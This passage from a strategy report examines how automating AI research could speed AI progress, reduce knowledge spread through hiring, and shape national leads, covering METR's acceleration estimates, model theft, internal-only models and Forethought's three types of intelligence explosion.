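METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to measuring speed. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers'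 models. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Researchers would have to work about five times faster to double overall AI progress, according to a guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Experiments also need computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

Mowshowitz (2026) is more impressed by the trend in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). He notes that METR found no clear bottleneck and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but the extrapolation is based on about a year of data from one company, and METR's alternative analyses give speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9.

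### Fewer people to hire

Automation would most directly reduce the spread of ideas through job moves. If AI did most of the work at Google DeepMind and only 10 people knew an idea instead of 50, the average wait until one of them joined a rival would rise from 3.2 months to 16 months, by the earlier estimate. AI systems don't change employers. A company can also record everything they write and erase what they remember, which it can't do with its staff.

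Know-how may already be moving from people to machines. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken down. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who asks an agent for help still gets the experiment working, but may learn less that another employer could use.

Fewer job moves would lengthen the domestic lag more than the foreign one, because American companies rely on hiring much more than Chinese companies do to learn what other American companies know. If the domestic lag rose from two months to five while the foreign lag stayed at seven, the four-month takeoff in the table would belong to one company instead of one country. California's ban on non-competes would do little to prevent this, since it makes it easier for people to change companies but not for the AI systems doing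 the research.

Companies are also hiding how they automate research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Those competitors include both OpenAI and Moonshot.

Such secrecy could also keep rivals from knowing that a takeoff had started, and so deprive them of the encouragement they usually get from seeing that something can be done. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that outsiders rely almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for evidence of automated AI research.

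### Faster copying and stolen models

Rivals also have AI, which could help them reproduce a result from very few clues. Earlier we imagined a team that needed ten and a half weeks on average to find the one training recipe out of 20 that worked. If agents let it test recipes five times faster, it would need about two weeks. Testing recipes takes chips as well as agents, and American companies have more of both than Chinese companies do. Faster copying would therefore shorten the domestic lag more than the foreign one, and could cancel some or all of the effect of fewer job moves.

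Theft could have the opposite effect on the two lags. The files Linwei Ding stole included no trained model, but a thief who took a model that could do AI research would get something close to a research staff. Automation may also make tacit knowledge easier to steal, because agents can keep a written record of every failed experiment, while an engineer who changes jobs remembers only some of them.

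A thief with a tenth of the owner's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model, so it would fall behind again unless it kept stealing. But theft could still greatly shorten the foreign lag without helping American rivals, who would risk prosecution if they tried it. If the domestic lag were five months and theft cut the foreign lag to three, a foreign government would catch up before any other American company did, so the takeoff wouldn't produce a national lead, however long it lasted.

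Automation does not remove the shared suppliers, either, since Anthropic would need more of their machines if AI did more of its research.

### Would companies keep their best models to themselves?

Followers can't train on the answers of a model they aren't allowed to use. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, many of them current or former employees of frontier companies. Twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that could greatly speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. The rest gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

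The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten researchers mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip used to serve customers can't be used for research at the same time. A former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, few customers could outbid the company's own research team for computing.

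Money was also the main reason for expecting a public release. One startup founder pointed out that AI companies need growing revenue because they have to keep raising billions of dollars. But a company might earn that revenue without releasing its best model. A PhD student expected companies to use the best model to train cheaper ones and sell only those. Followers could distil the cheaper models but would never see the original's answers. This would probably hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, because the Chinese companies have fewer other ways to learn.

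Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample was not random. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the public partly supports the prediction. But OpenAI released a model of about the same strength 58 days after Anthropic's staff got access, so keeping Mythos Preview private did not give Anthropic a long lead. A model that could do most of Anthropic's research might have given it a longer one.

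### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes further improvements faster. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three kinds by how much of the work AI has taken over. The percentages are their rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

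| Kind | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | Months, to train a model | 50% | Owners of AI chips and the best algorithms, mostly American |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months, to make new chips | 75% | The same owners, and chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
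| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | 90% | All of these, and countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI companies to automate software research first, because it needs no physical work and the companies already have the data. Chip research is harder to automate, partly because its specialists pass their skills from master to apprentice. AI companies don't employ those specialists, so they would struggle to get records of their work to train on.

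A software explosion fits this report's thesis best because it needs only chips and algorithms that American companies already have, though it is also the kind most likely to leave one company in control. An AI-technology explosion would depend on an alliance, even though allies such as France have gained little from the American lead so far. In a full-stack explosion, China's industry could matter more than its six-month lag in AI models.

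Whether a software explosion speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. The estimate that Forethought uses for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model with a fixed number of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers are by then twice as productive, so:

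time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long, and the explosion fizzles out. The next table shows how long a software explosion would last if the first doubling took one month and no doubling took less than a day, about the fastest pace that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider possible. They think software might improve about a trillion-fold before it reaches physical limits, but in one of their scenarios progress slows after a thousand-fold gain.

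| r | Thousand-fold gain (10 doublings) | Trillion-fold gain (40 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 3.6 | 2.6 months | 3.5 months |

Five of these six takeoffs last between two and seven months, the two illustrative lags, so they would be national. But this assumes that the first doubling takes one month. If it took three months, all six would last longer than seven months and spread worldwide. For a trillion-fold takeoff to finish within two months when r is 1.2, the first doubling would have to take less than five days.

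The model also leaves out the roughly three months it now takes to train a top AI model. The fastest doublings would have to come from much shorter training runs or from changes that don't require training a new AI model from scratch. And r would probably fall as software approached its limits.

Companies could also slow a takeoff deliberately. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei urged the industry on 12 September 2026 to improve AI more slowly. If every company slowed down but ideas kept spreading at their usual speed, more followers would join before the leader finished. A company that stopped alone would lose part of its lead. After a security incident that summer, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, a quarter of a two-month lead.

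### Could followers copy fast enough?

In their 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo and Davidson agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if followers had AI as good as the leader's. They also discussed what would happen if the followers' AI were six months behind.

Kokotajlo imagined a country whose research ran a hundred times faster than normal. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, a project six months behind at that stage does not yet have AI that matches the best human researchers. Its AI would speed up the work of reverse-engineering a foreign product, but by far less than a hundredfold. Even if that work took only a month or two, the leading country would probably have replaced the product by then.

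Davidson calculated that six months in such an explosion would multiply effective compute by about a million. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that a German company using Chinese AI might well be too slow to catch up.

But Davidson thought followers could recover later. Once the software explosion ended, their AI would become nearly as good as the leader's. If the leader still needed years to build robots and factories, the followers would have time to copy them. Kokotajlo expected the software explosion to overlap with the building of robots and factories, so a leader six months ahead might control more than half of the world's useful industry before the followers' AI caught up. They therefore disagree largely about how fast machines can build other machines, and nobody has good evidence on that.

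They also disagreed about how much the leader would need other companies. Davidson said that ASML, for example, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that a company with superhuman AI could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep important data offline and some of their knowledge only in people's heads.

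Computing power could matter more than a head start. Kokotajlo started to describe a case in which Israel led by six months with 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had over ten times as much. He dropped it because he thought the United States would catch up quite fast.

Followers might also be able to rent the leader's own AI. German engineers, for example, could then use it to copy American products. Davidson thought competing American companies would be more likely to allow this than a single dominant one.

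Davidson raised a more basic problem for a national lead. If no single company can outgrow the world, why would the winning group include only American companies, when ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have so much to offer? He answered that the US government would have to restrict trade to keep foreigners out. Another answer, at present, is that American companies learn one another's methods first. If automation ends most of that exchange, a national lead will depend much more on export controls and on who owns the chips.
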